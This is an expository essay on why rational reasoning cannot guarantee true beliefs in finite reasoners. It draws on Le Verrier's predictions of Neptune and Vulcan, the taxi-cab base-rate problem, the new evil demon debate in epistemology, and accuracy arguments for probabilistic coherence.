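# Why rational reasoning does not guarantee true beliefs in finite reasoners

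## Reasoning well and being right

A rational procedure is a way of forming and revising beliefs that handles the available evidence well. A belief is correct if it agrees with the facts. People value good reasoning largely because it tends to produce correct beliefs, but a reasoner can do everything properly and still be wrong. This is true of every person and machine, because all of them are finite, or "bounded", reasoners, with limited evidence, time, memory and computing power. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have each worked out part of the explanation. The career of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier (1811–1877) illustrates the problem clearly, because he made nearly the same inference twice and only one of his conclusions was true.

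### Neptune and Vulcan

Alexis Bouvard published tables of the motion of Uranus in 1821. Twenty years later the planet was two arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) from the position his tables predicted. Le Verrier complained that people had simply followed their imaginations to explain the discrepancy, proposing the resistance of the ether, a large satellite, an unknown planet, and even a law of gravitation that weakens far from the Sun (quoted in Berche and Medina, 2024, *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*).

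Le Verrier took up the problem in 1845. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Urbain Jean Joseph Leverrier* (2008), he first computed a more exact Newtonian theory of Uranus, then showed that no change to the assumed masses of Jupiter and Saturn would remove the discrepancy, and only then looked for another planet. He published its position on 31 August 1846. Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, received a letter from him on 23 September and found Neptune the same day, 52 arcminutes from the predicted place. The English astronomer John Couch Adams had independently made much the same calculation.

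The other case was Mercury, whose perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, creeps forward. In the modern figures that Berche and Medina reproduce, an observer on Earth sees an advance of about 5,600 arcseconds a century (3,600 arcseconds make a degree). The slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,026 and the pull of the other planets for about 532, which leaves roughly 43. Le Verrier, with the data he had, made the remainder 38. According to MacTutor's *12th September*, he presented his explanation to the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 12 September 1859. He proposed that there was unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, either a planet or a belt of small bodies. He leaned towards the belt, since a single planet would have had to be about the size of Mercury and somebody would have noticed it. The proposed planet was named Vulcan, but it does not exist. In November 1915 Albert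 Einstein announced, in *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, that general relativity explains Mercury's motion "qualitatively and quantitatively" without extra matter, and in *Foundation of General Relativity* he gave the calculated advance as 43 arcseconds a century.

*Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) calls the Vulcan inference "a similar line of reasoning" to the one that had found Neptune. Each time, Le Verrier started from a gap between observed and computed motion, kept Newton's law, and inferred a mass that the computation had left out. Logic did not require him to keep the law, because a failed prediction shows that the theory or some assumption used with it (the number of planets, for instance) is wrong, but not which one. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis. Yet changing the law worked badly in both cases. Friedrich Bessel's attempt for Uranus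 in the 1820s had failed by the 1840s. For Mercury, Asaph Hall found in 1894 that gravity falling off with the power 2.00000016 of distance, instead of 2, would yield the missing arcseconds, but the same exponent gave wrong results for the other planets.

The two cases differed somewhat from the start, since Le Verrier could use the irregularities of Uranus to work out where to point a telescope, whereas for Mercury he had to explain why nobody had already seen the body responsible. But most of what now separates the cases came later. The philosopher of science George Smith (Smith, in *Closing the Loop*) argues that astronomers accepted a proposed source of a discrepancy only if it made some further difference that they could check. Neptune passed this test because it appeared as a disc in the telescope and also disturbed Saturn, but Vulcan never did. According to *Theoretical terms of contemporary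 cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017), Le Verrier admitted that an object reported as the new planet was too light to cause the effect, and later predicted appearances failed to occur, but he went on believing. Einstein, in *Relativity*, dismissed the classical explanations of Mercury's orbit as improbable hypotheses devised solely for the purpose. That was a fair description of the explanations that remained by then, but it is less fair to the Le Verrier of 1859, since Neptune was also a body devised to account for one orbit until Galle looked for it. Le Verrier's original inference to Vulcan was reasonable, but continuing to believe in it after repeated failures was much less so.

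The success was also not quite as complete as the usual story suggests. Smith notes that Le Verrier and Adams both got Neptune's orbit badly wrong and made its mass much too large. Their predicted positions were good mostly because the observations happened to fall on either side of 1821, when Uranus passed Neptune and the pull between them was strongest.

### Four combinations

To believe a claim is to take it to be true. Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Evidence is harder to define. Smith treats it as a relation between data and claims that go beyond the data. For example, a recorded position of Uranus is only a number until reasoning connects it with something like a hidden planet. Whether a procedure is rational depends only on how the reasoner got from the evidence to the belief, while whether the belief is correct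 depends only on the facts. A rational procedure can therefore lead to a false belief, and an irrational one can lead to a true belief.

Suppose four drivers each believe they have enough petrol to reach the next town. Anna relies on her gauge, which has worked for years. It shows half full, and the tank is half full, so her belief is well reasoned and true. Ben's gauge has been just as reliable and also shows half full, but the needle stuck overnight and his tank is nearly empty. His belief is well reasoned but false. Carla's gauge shows empty, but she ignores it because her horoscope promised a smooth journey. The gauge is broken and her tank is full, so her belief is badly reasoned but true. Dev trusts the same horoscope over a gauge that also shows empty, but his gauge works and he runs out of petrol on the way. His belief is badly reasoned and false.

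Anna and Ben had the same evidence and reasoned from it in the same way. Rechecking his reasoning would not have helped Ben, because the fault was in the gauge's needle. He could have tapped the gauge, but that would have given him different evidence. Carla's safe arrival does not make her method a good one, since the method will eventually leave her stranded. Le Verrier reasoned well and was right in 1846, as Anna was, but in 1859 his position was close to Ben's.

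### What a guarantee would be

A reasoning procedure guarantees true beliefs only if each belief it produces is true in every situation where the reasoner could have the same evidence. When a claim could be either true or false given the same evidence, a procedure that gives either answer will sometimes be wrong. The procedure can avoid this error only by withholding belief whenever the evidence leaves both possibilities open. A driver who followed this rule would never believe a fuel gauge, because a faulty gauge can show the same reading as a working one.

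Deduction looks like an exception. An argument is deductively valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false, so a reasoner who starts from truths and argues validly will end with truths. But the reasoner has to get the premises from somewhere. Consider this argument:

- Whenever a planet departs from its calculated Newtonian path, matter missing from the calculation is pulling on it.
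- Mercury departs from its calculated Newtonian path.
- Therefore matter missing from the calculation is pulling on Mercury.

The argument is valid and its second premise is true, but its conclusion is false because the general premise is false. If Uranus replaces Mercury, the argument is still valid and the general premise is still false, but the conclusion is true. So a valid argument can have false premises, and a true conclusion does not show that the premises are true.

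Astronomers had good reasons for that general premise, but they were reasoning inductively, from observed cases to cases not yet observed. In an inductive argument, unlike a deductive one, every premise can be true and the reasoning good while the conclusion is false. Smith describes about the best inductive case anyone had assembled. By the end of the nineteenth century, Newtonian calculations matched the observed places of the planets to within two or three arcseconds, roughly a hundred times better than Kepler's older rules, and no scientific theory had undergone more extensive or stringent testing. Newton had rightly called his theory provisional, because he had reached it by generalising. Within three decades of the 1887 bicentenary of his *Principia*, general relativity was replacing Newton's theory.

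Two centuries of evidence had not established that Newton's general law was exactly true, but the evidence was still valuable. Smith stresses that the physical details astronomers had discovered by relying on Newton's theory, such as which bodies disturb which orbits, survived the change of theory intact, and that the old law still holds approximately over a restricted range.

### The taxi-cab problem

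When evidence falls short of proof, the reasoner needs a rule for how far it should move a credence. The credence before taking in a piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E given H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The theorem follows from the rules of probability, so credences that obey those rules also satisfy the theorem.

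A standard exercise, as worded in Hofstra University's *Base-Rate Fallacy*, illustrates the theorem. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identified the cab as Blue. The court tested him in similar visibility, on a sample of cabs that was half Blue and half Green, and he was right 80% of the time. The problem is to find the probability that the cab was Blue.

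In 100 such accidents, the cab would be Blue in 15, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The cab would be Green in the other 85, and he would wrongly call 17 of those Blue. He would therefore say "Blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, so the credence in Blue should be 12/29, or about 0.41. His testimony raises this credence well above the prior of 0.15, but not past one half.

Most people answer differently. Futility Closet's *The Taxicab Problem* (2019), which draws on a 1981 report by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, notes that most subjects put the probability above 50% and some above 80%. *Structuring Base Rates* discusses a version with the colours swapped, in which most subjects answer 80%. These subjects give the witness's success rate and ignore the scarcity of the rarer cabs.

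The 0.41 figure depends on assumptions that the story does not fully state. The share of Blue cabs in the city has to equal their share of accidents like this one, which would be false if the Blue company ran most of the night shifts. The witness has to be 80% accurate for each colour separately, not just on average, and as accurate on the night as he was in the test. Cal State Fullerton's *Instructions for The Cab Problem* avoids two of these difficulties by giving the share of accidents instead of cabs and stating that the witness identified 80% of each colour correctly. Some psychologists and philosophers dispute the standard answer for such reasons, and hold that other answers can be rational too.

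If the assumptions hold, a reasoner who hears the witness say "Blue" and concludes that the cab was probably Green has reasoned correctly, but in 41% of such cases the cab was Blue. Someone who simply believes the witness does worse and is wrong in 59% of them.

Over all 100 accidents, the careful reasoner concludes that the cab was Green whatever the witness says (when the witness says "Green", the credence in Green rises to about 0.96), and so is wrong in the 15 accidents that involve a Blue cab. No procedure could make fewer errors on this evidence. The believer is wrong in 20 accidents, but is right in 12 where the careful reasoner is wrong.

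### The ways in which a reasoner is finite

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term "bounded rationality", distinguished two senses in which behaviour can be called rational. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, however the agent arrived at it. It is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. This differs slightly from the distinction between correctness and rational procedure, because the best choice under the conditions can still turn out badly. But Simon's reason for caring about procedure applies to belief as much as to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the "economic man" he objected to as an agent with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to solve the resulting optimisation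 problem. Simon wanted a standard that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. A shortcut can be the rational choice by such a standard if the improvement from a better answer would not justify the extra effort of finding it.

Unlike economic man, a real reasoner has limited evidence, time and memory. The Greenwich observatory lacked a star map accurate enough to pick out Neptune easily, while Galle had just received one. Calculation also takes time. Newton wrote that to work out all the mutual pulls of the planets at once "exceeds, if I am not mistaken, the force of any human mind", and Le Verrier, who spent thirty years and more than 4,000 printed pages on the planets, had to use interpolation where the full expansions grew too large. Memory limits both the cab witness, who testifies to what he retains of a few seconds at night, and the juror, who has to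 keep in mind the witness's error rate and the proportions of the city's cabs.

The last limit is that a reasoner can only compare hypotheses it can represent. The cab calculation divides all the credence between Blue and Green, leaving none for the possibility that the car merely resembled a cab. Le Verrier could compare a planet, a belt of small bodies, and a law of gravitation that was not quite exact, but he could not consider general relativity because nobody had yet thought of it.

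## Whether a justified belief can be false

Rob looks up the football scores in his newspaper and reads that United beat City 3–2. The line is a misprint, and City won 3–2. The example comes from an online discussion, *Rational = true?*, and most participants accept that Rob, like the driver whose fuel gauge had stuck, has a rational but false belief.

One participant objects that the rational response is only a high credence that United won, not an outright belief. That is fair, but a credence of 0.99 in something false is still very inaccurate. Another points out that Rob could never say of himself that the rational belief is that United won and the true belief is that City won. Only someone who knows about the misprint, and so has evidence Rob lacks, can say that. So people can notice rational false beliefs in others or in their own past, but they cannot identify one among their current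 beliefs.

Whether Rob's belief is also justified depends on what justification is. Philosophers call a belief justified when it is properly held, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ideas of what that requires. On one, a belief is justified to the degree that it fits the believer's evidence. On the other, justification gives a belief a high objective probability of being true, which the belief has if it comes from a reliable source. Rob's belief does well by both standards, since the paper was his evidence and its scores are nearly always right. Separating the two ideas requires an example of someone with excellent evidence but hopelessly unreliable beliefs.

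### The new evil demon

Descartes imagined a demon powerful enough to give him false experiences of an external world, and asked how he could know that he was not its victim. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Lehrer and Cohen (1983) supposed instead that the demon is deceiving us, and asked whether our beliefs would still be justified. They answered that we would be "just as well justified" as if there were no demon. They credit this argument to Stewart Cohen alone, and he developed it further in *Justification and truth* (Cohen, 1984). The philosopher Ernest Sosa remarks that the problem is related to Descartes's but distinct from it.

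Graham gives a modern version in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Her psychological duplicate, Vicki, floats in a vat of nutrients while a supercomputer feeds her the same perceptions. Vicki also believes that she is walking around a park. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, and she cannot find out, because she could only check her perceptions against other perceptions from the computer.

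The two women are duplicates in a particular sense. Some mental states are "factive", meaning that nobody can be in them unless their content is true. Knowing that it is raining is factive, while believing that it is raining, or seeming to see rain, is not. Norma and Vicki have all the same non-factive mental states. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Vicki has the same experiences as Norma, and the same reasons for her beliefs.
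2. If two people have the same experiences and reasons, their beliefs are equally justified.
3. Norma's beliefs about the park are justified.
4. So Vicki's beliefs about the park are justified.
5. Those beliefs are nearly all false, and Vicki's way of forming them is unreliable.
6. So a justified belief need not be true, and need not come from a reliable process.

The argument is valid, so anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give up a premise. Philosophers have tried giving up each of them.

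Some doubt that Vicki could have Norma's experiences at all. According to anti-individualism, what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Somebody who grew up where "gold" meant a different yellow metal would not have our thoughts about gold, and somebody who has spent her whole life in a vat might not have our thoughts about trees. Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer use this view to defend reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives a version of the case that avoids this doubt. The victim lives normally until her thirtieth birthday, and so acquires ordinary thoughts, and the demon begins deceiving her the next day. Her beliefs that day seem no less justified than they were the day before.

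Sceptics deny that even Norma's beliefs are justified. Littlejohn, in *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, notes that Norma and Vicki could be equals and the sceptics still be right, because both might be equally unjustified. He cites Peter Unger, who held both that justification depends only on non-factive mental states and that it requires truth. If both claims are true, a single deceived duplicate is enough to make Norma's beliefs unjustified too. Most people in this debate set scepticism aside and grant that Norma is justified, so the argument depends on the claim that she and Vicki are equals.

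### The internalist case

Internalists about justification accept that a justified belief can be false. *The demon that makes us go mental* (Egeland 2018) defends a version of internalism in which what a person has justification to believe depends entirely on her non-factive mental states. If those states stay the same, no change in the outside world can affect her justification.

A justified belief can be false mainly because justification evaluates the believer's conduct. Lehrer and Cohen describe it as an evaluation of how well someone has pursued her epistemic goals, and Vicki has pursued hers as well as Norma has. Cohen, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that we do not hold a person responsible for "circumstances beyond his ken". Richard Foley similarly argues that our beliefs could be rational even if our own world were a demon world, so rational belief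 does not guarantee truth. Foley does not consider this a defect in rationality, since someone can reason as well as possible and still have false beliefs because of the world she is in.

In *Epistemic Value and the New Evil Demon*, Madison supports the verdict that Vicki's beliefs are justified by asking what she ought to believe instead. If she disbelieved what she seems to see, or suspended judgement, she would be thinking something like "it seems to me that there is a path here, and I have no reason to doubt it, but I do not believe it", which is absurd. Madison also argues that the best explanation of why nobody can blame Vicki is that her beliefs are justified. This argument is weaker, because Madison grants that a person can be blameless without being justified, and opponents think Vicki is such a person.

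Egeland describes a less extreme case than the brain in a vat. Claire, a collector, remembers buying a ring from a dealer she believed was honest, and she believes the ring is Viking. But the dealer was a swindler and the ring is a replica. Her belief seems no less justified than if the dealer had been honest.

The internalist has to explain why anyone should want justification if justified beliefs can be so thoroughly false. Laurence BonJour, himself an internalist, wrote in 1985 that justification would be "of dubious worth" if it did not make true beliefs more likely. Lehrer and Cohen answer that justification is connected with truth from the believer's own point of view. On their theory, a belief is justified only if, given everything else the person accepts, she is probably reliable about such matters. Vicki meets this condition because, given what she accepts, demons and vats are very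 improbable. Lehrer and Cohen grant that she lacks a second kind of justification, which a belief has only if it would still be probable after one removed every error from what she accepts. Madison goes further and concludes that justification is valuable for its own sake, even where it leads to no truths. That conclusion is consistent, but anyone who wants justified beliefs mainly to get true ones will find it hard to accept.

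### Reliabilist replies

Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, published in 1979, starts from that ordinary reason for wanting justification. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and if no other reliable process available to the believer would have led her to drop it. Perception and memory are such processes, unlike wishful thinking. A reliable process can still occasionally produce a false belief, so Goldman can call Rob justified. But Vicki's perception produces almost only false beliefs, so the theory seems to count all of them as unjustified.

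Some reliabilists accept this, a response that Graham, borrowing a word from Sosa, calls "heroic". Jack Lyons, for example, holds that Vicki's beliefs are rational but not justified, since justification has to be a good route to truth and hers is not. The usual objection is that most epistemologists find the verdict very hard to believe, and Cohen regards "rational" and "justified" as virtual synonyms. If the two words mean different things, though, much of the disagreement disappears, because Lyons and Cohen agree that Vicki thinks rationally and gets nearly everything wrong.

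Goldman preferred to change the theory. In 1986 he proposed that a process confers justification if it is reliable in "normal worlds", meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. Perception is reliable in those worlds, so Vicki's beliefs count as justified. He gave this up two years later because it was unclear whose general beliefs counted, or which ones, and because of a counterexample he credited to Cohen. In the counterexample, beings sense their surroundings accurately by clairvoyance, using waves that do not exist in our world. Their beliefs seem justified, but the theory counts them as unjustified because clairvoyance is not reliable in normal worlds.

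His next proposal distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified if the process behind it is reliable where the believer uses it, and weakly justified if the process is unreliable but the believer is blameless. Norma's beliefs are strongly justified and Vicki's are weakly justified. BonJour objected that the intuition was that Vicki is as justified as Norma, not that she has a lesser kind of justification. One could answer him by dropping unreliability from the definition of weak justification, so that both women have it. But someone brainwashed into a belief may be blameless too, and Vicki's beliefs have more in their favour than that person's belief does.

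Sosa and Juan Comesaña proposed that "justified" works like "here", which refers to a different place depending on the speaker. On their view, when we call a belief justified, we mean that the process behind it is reliable in our world. Perception is reliable in our world, so we speak truly when we call Vicki's beliefs justified. Graham objects that if Vicki calls her own beliefs justified, she speaks falsely, because she is talking about her world. The clairvoyant beings raise a similar difficulty, since they can truly call their beliefs justified but we would be wrong to agree with them.

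Baysan (2017), in *A New Response to the New Evil Demon Problem*, argues that reliabilists had no need to revise their view, because reliability is a disposition and a thing can have a disposition without showing it. A fragile vase stays fragile even if a sorcerer protects it with a spell every time someone strikes it. In the same way, Vicki's perception could be reliable even though the demon spoils the result every time. Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, replies with a demon that exists in every possible world where its victims exist and deceives them in all of those worlds. Their perception could not possibly produce truths, so it is hard to see in what sense it is disposed to, yet their beliefs seem as justified as ever. This reply assumes a lot about the demon, and Madison's other reply is simpler and more convincing. A vase is fragile because of its own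 structure, whereas the reliability of a way of forming beliefs also depends on the environment, which is what differs between Norma and Vicki.

Graham's own account builds on a proposal by Tyler Burge. For Burge, justification depends on whether perception is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which it acquired its capacity to represent things. This gives the verdicts most people want about both Vicki and the clairvoyants. But Graham asks why reliability somewhere else should help justify Vicki's beliefs in the vat. He compares it to Scottish banknotes, which are worth nothing in a New Jersey cafe even though they would buy coffee in Glasgow.

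Graham's answer depends on the idea of a biological function. Hearts exist today partly because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Graham assumes that human perception similarly has the function of reliably producing true beliefs. By definition, perception then works normally if it works in the way that reliably produced true beliefs when it acquired this function. He distinguishes several grades of warrant, a word he uses interchangeably with justification. A perceptual belief has the first grade if the perceptual system is working normally, and the second if the system is also in normal conditions. Norma's beliefs have both grades, but Vicki's have only the first. Her perceptual system is like a car in perfect order on a garage lift, which cannot take anyone anywhere. BonJour's complaint against Goldman has less force against Graham's view, because both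 women's beliefs have the first grade.

The account only partly satisfies internalists. Natural selection does not always favour accuracy, and a rabbit may do better with a sense of danger that is usually wrong. So there could be a being with exactly Vicki's experiences whose perceptual system had never been reliable anywhere. Graham holds that this being's perceptual beliefs would have no warrant at all, while an internalist would say that they are as justified as Vicki's. Descartes could avoid choosing between these views because he believed that God, who is no deceiver, made perception reliable in every possible world, and Berkeley could avoid it because he constructed physical objects out of experiences. Few philosophers still accept either guarantee, so Graham thinks that everyone now has to decide whether experience justifies beliefs even when it is not a reliable guide to anything.

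### Justification and excuse

Timothy Williamson, Jonathan Sutton and Littlejohn reject the conclusion about truth as well as the one about reliability. Williamson's approach is called "knowledge-first" because he uses knowledge to explain evidence and justification, rather than defining knowledge as belief with extra ingredients. Sutton holds that a belief is justified only if it is knowledge. Littlejohn holds that a justified belief must at least be true. On these views, even Rob's belief is unjustified, although his newspaper was reliable.

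This seems less harsh given J. L. Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses, which Littlejohn adopts. Suppose a man takes home somebody else's umbrella, which looks exactly like his own. To justify this, he would have to show that there was sufficient reason to take it. To excuse it, he can admit that there was not and explain why he is not to blame. Littlejohn thinks beliefs work the same way. If the rule is to believe only what is true, Rob has broken it, but he has a very good excuse. Williamson says that the victim of a sceptical scenario has a "cast-iron excuse". According to Littlejohn, our sympathy for Vicki cannot show that her beliefs are justified, since we would feel the same sympathy if they were merely excusable. He also denies that a rule is bad just because a demon could trick people into breaking it.

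Williamson also denies that Norma and Vicki have the same reasons. He identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. Rob's evidence therefore includes the fact that the paper reported a United win, but not that United won. Norma's evidence includes facts about the park, and Vicki's does not. Littlejohn makes a similar argument against internalists, which Egeland discusses using the case of Claire and her ring. In a variant of the case, Blaire has all of Claire's non-factive mental states, but Blaire's dealer really was honest. Blaire knows that he was honest, so that fact is surely part of her evidence. Anyone who thinks Claire and Blaire have the same evidence must deny that Blaire can know such things, deny that knowing something is enough to make it evidence, or accept that evidence can be false.

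Egeland accepts that evidence can be false. In his view, what matters for justification is that Claire and Blaire both believe that the dealer was honest, and it makes no difference that Blaire also knows it. This creates a problem, because false pieces of evidence might contradict one another. Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of the evidence, which is zero if the evidence is contradictory. Egeland suggests excluding inconsistent evidence, but concedes that this looks arbitrary without some independent reason for it. Williamson's account also has an awkward result. Nico Silins observes that if confidence should match evidence, Norma ought to be more confident that she has hands than Vicki ought to be, even though everything seems the same to both of them. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, also treats the demon as a challenge to the idea that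 evidence is knowledge.

James Pryor's example of three people in the power of a demon is a problem for the appeal to excuses. The first believes whatever he feels like believing. The second tries to follow the evidence of his senses, but brainwashing or a drug has distorted his reasoning. The third reasons perfectly well from his misleading experiences. Neither the second nor the third is to blame, yet the third seems to be doing something right that the second is not. Calling their beliefs merely excusable leaves this difference unexplained.

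Williamson replies that a belief is fully excusable only if it comes from a disposition to follow the proper rules. Egeland answers with one of Williamson's own cases. Connie is a competent mathematician who announces that 179 is and is not prime, because a device has scrambled her short-term memory. She has the right disposition and is exercising it, but her reasoning has gone wrong in a way the third victim's has not. Littlejohn thinks excuses can work in quite different ways, so he could say that the third victim has a better kind of excuse than Connie. But to explain why it is better, he would have to point out that the third victim reasoned well from his experiences, which is the feature internalists call justification.

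Appeals to intuition do not settle the matter. Egeland says that most professional philosophers seem to side with the internalists, though he bases this on the published literature rather than a survey. He also reports experiments by John Turri in which non-philosophers tended to judge the other way. Egeland would give more weight to the experts, but their disagreement over what "justified" means weakens his case.

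### What the dispute changes

All of these philosophers can agree that Rob read the newspaper carefully, drew the sensible conclusion, and was wrong through no fault of his own. They disagree about whether his belief was justified. Cohen and Goldman would say it was, and that Rob was unlucky that the newspaper was wrong. Littlejohn would say that Rob broke a rule for belief, though he had no way of knowing it, and that his careful reading gives him an excuse rather than a justification.

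Whether Rob's belief counts as justified bears on what he may tell other people. Suppose he tells a colleague that United won. Many philosophers think people should assert only what they know. By that rule, Rob should not have said it, although nobody could blame him. Sutton argues that if a belief is justified, asserting it must also be proper. If Sutton is right, the rule conflicts with the view that Rob's belief was justified. Jennifer Lackey avoids the conflict by rejecting the rule, because she thinks even a demon's victims can make proper assertions.

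Neither answer gives Rob a way to avoid the mistake. If justified beliefs can be false, being justified does not guarantee that he is right. If they cannot be false, he has no way to tell which of his careful beliefs are justified, because a misprinted score looks just like a correct one. Advice to believe only what he knows would not have helped, because he thought he knew that United had won and so would have thought he was already following it.

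## What consistent beliefs secure

Rob could have checked whether his beliefs were consistent just by thinking, though he could not have discovered the misprint that way. If he believed both that United won the match and that City won it, at least one of those beliefs had to be false. Consistency is easier to check than truth, so it would be useful if consistent beliefs were also more likely to be true.

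All-or-nothing beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. The matching standard for credences is coherence, which requires them to obey the laws of probability. A logical truth must get credence 1, no credence can be below 0, and the credence that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. So a forecaster who gives credence 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain tomorrow is incoherent, because the two must add up to 1.

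A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) treats a credence as an estimate of that value, drawing on Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. A guess at how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats is either right or wrong, while an estimate is better the closer it comes to the actual number. That makes 3.27 a sensible estimate, even though nobody can get 3.27 hits.

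The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the sum of the squared differences between the credence in each claim and the claim's truth value. Joyce averages the squared differences instead, which halves the figures below but changes nothing else. A perfect score is 0, and the worst score on a question with two possible answers is 2.

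The score can improve even when the number of right and wrong verdicts stays the same. In the taxi-cab problem, listening to the witness made the careful reasoner's credences more accurate, although it prevented none of her 15 errors. If she had ignored him and kept her credences at 0.85 and 0.15, her average score over the 100 accidents would have been 0.255. Applying Bayes' theorem to his testimony lowered it to about 0.198.

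### Dutch books

The oldest well-known argument for coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is about betting. Suppose the forecaster with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays £1.20 and collects £1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences had added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her instead.

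One objection is that she could refuse to bet. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara raised a more serious one in 1979, that losing money has nothing to do with whether her beliefs are true. Brian Skyrms answers that the loss only illustrates a deeper fault. The two tickets together are worth exactly £1, but she values them at £1.20 because they come to her under two descriptions. Joyce accepts this reading but points out that the fault is still in how she values things. To criticise her beliefs as beliefs, one needs to show that they represent the world worse than they could.

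### Joyce's theorem

In the rain forecast, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if it rains, and the same total if it stays dry. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, and a lower score means greater accuracy. So the forecaster can know before the weather arrives that another pair of credences is more accurate than hers.

This is easiest to see on a square with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis. Rain is the corner (1, 0) and dry weather is the corner (0, 1). The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal that joins those corners, and a pair's Brier score is its squared distance from the corner that turns out to be true. A forecaster at (0.6, 0.6) can move to the nearest point on the diagonal, (0.5, 0.5). This step is at right angles to the diagonal, so by Pythagoras's theorem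 it brings her closer to both corners and lowers her score by the squared length of the step, 0.02, whether or not it rains. Joyce's own example is the pair (0.6, 0.2), which adds up to less than 1, and the same step takes it to (0.7, 0.3).

De Finetti had already proved the general result for squared scores of this kind, treating them as penalties in a game played for money. Joyce treated scores as measures of inaccuracy instead. He argued that any reasonable measure must meet six conditions, and proved that on every measure that meets them, each incoherent set of credences is "accuracy-dominated", meaning that some coherent set is more accurate in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that these arguments differ from betting arguments because they evaluate the beliefs themselves and not the results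 of acting on them. A similar argument applies to all-or-nothing belief. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it will not is sure to have one true belief and one false one. If a false belief does more harm than a true one does good, she would be better off believing neither.

Some of the six conditions are easy to accept. For example, raising a credence in a truth while leaving the others alone must improve accuracy. Another condition makes accuracy depend only on the credences and on which claims are true. One might object that this ignores how near a false belief is to the truth. Kepler thought the Earth's orbit was an ellipse, and Copernicus, on this telling, was equally sure it was a circle. Both were strictly wrong, but Kepler was nearer the truth. Joyce answers that Kepler's false belief led him to many more true ones, such as that the Earth's average distance from the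 Sun varies with the season, so his beliefs as a whole were more accurate.

The condition Joyce calls Weak Convexity is more contentious. It requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is less inaccurate than either. Joyce's motto for this is that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding up the plain differences between credences and truth values, without squaring them. Then 0.6 and 0.6 score 1.00 in either weather, and so do 0.5 and 0.5. No pair of credences between 0 and 1 beats any other in both weathers, because whatever a pair gains in one it loses in the other. The theorem therefore fails on this measure, which Weak Convexity excludes.

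Maher objects in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six conditions are implausible and that the argument fails without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, work of this kind now usually assumes instead that the measure is "strictly proper", which means that a coherent reasoner always expects her own credences to score better than any others. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the plain differences are not, since someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain would expect a better score from being certain of rain. This is a good reason to reject the plain differences, and it does not rely on Weak Convexity.

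### How much the theorem promises

For each incoherent set of credences, the theorem guarantees that some coherent set is more accurate. Other coherent sets may be less accurate, just as a club runner who is slower than one member of the national team may be faster than another. So coherent people are not necessarily more accurate than incoherent ones, as the Brier scores of four pairs of credences show.

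| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Coherent? | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | No | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 | 1.62 |

On a dry day, the coherent forecaster with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 does about three times as badly as the incoherent one. The only coherent forecasters sure to beat the incoherent one, whose credences are 0.6 and 0.6, are those with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51. A coherent forecaster who is certain of rain gets the worst possible score, 2.00, if the day stays dry.

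This inaccuracy is compatible with the theorem, because the forecaster's credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent. On strictly proper measures such as the Brier score, nothing dominates a coherent set of credences, because any change that would make it more accurate in one situation would make it less accurate in another. Coherence therefore removes one avoidable kind of inaccuracy, which adds 0.02 to the Brier score in this example. It does not prevent confidence in the wrong answer, which here adds 1.10.

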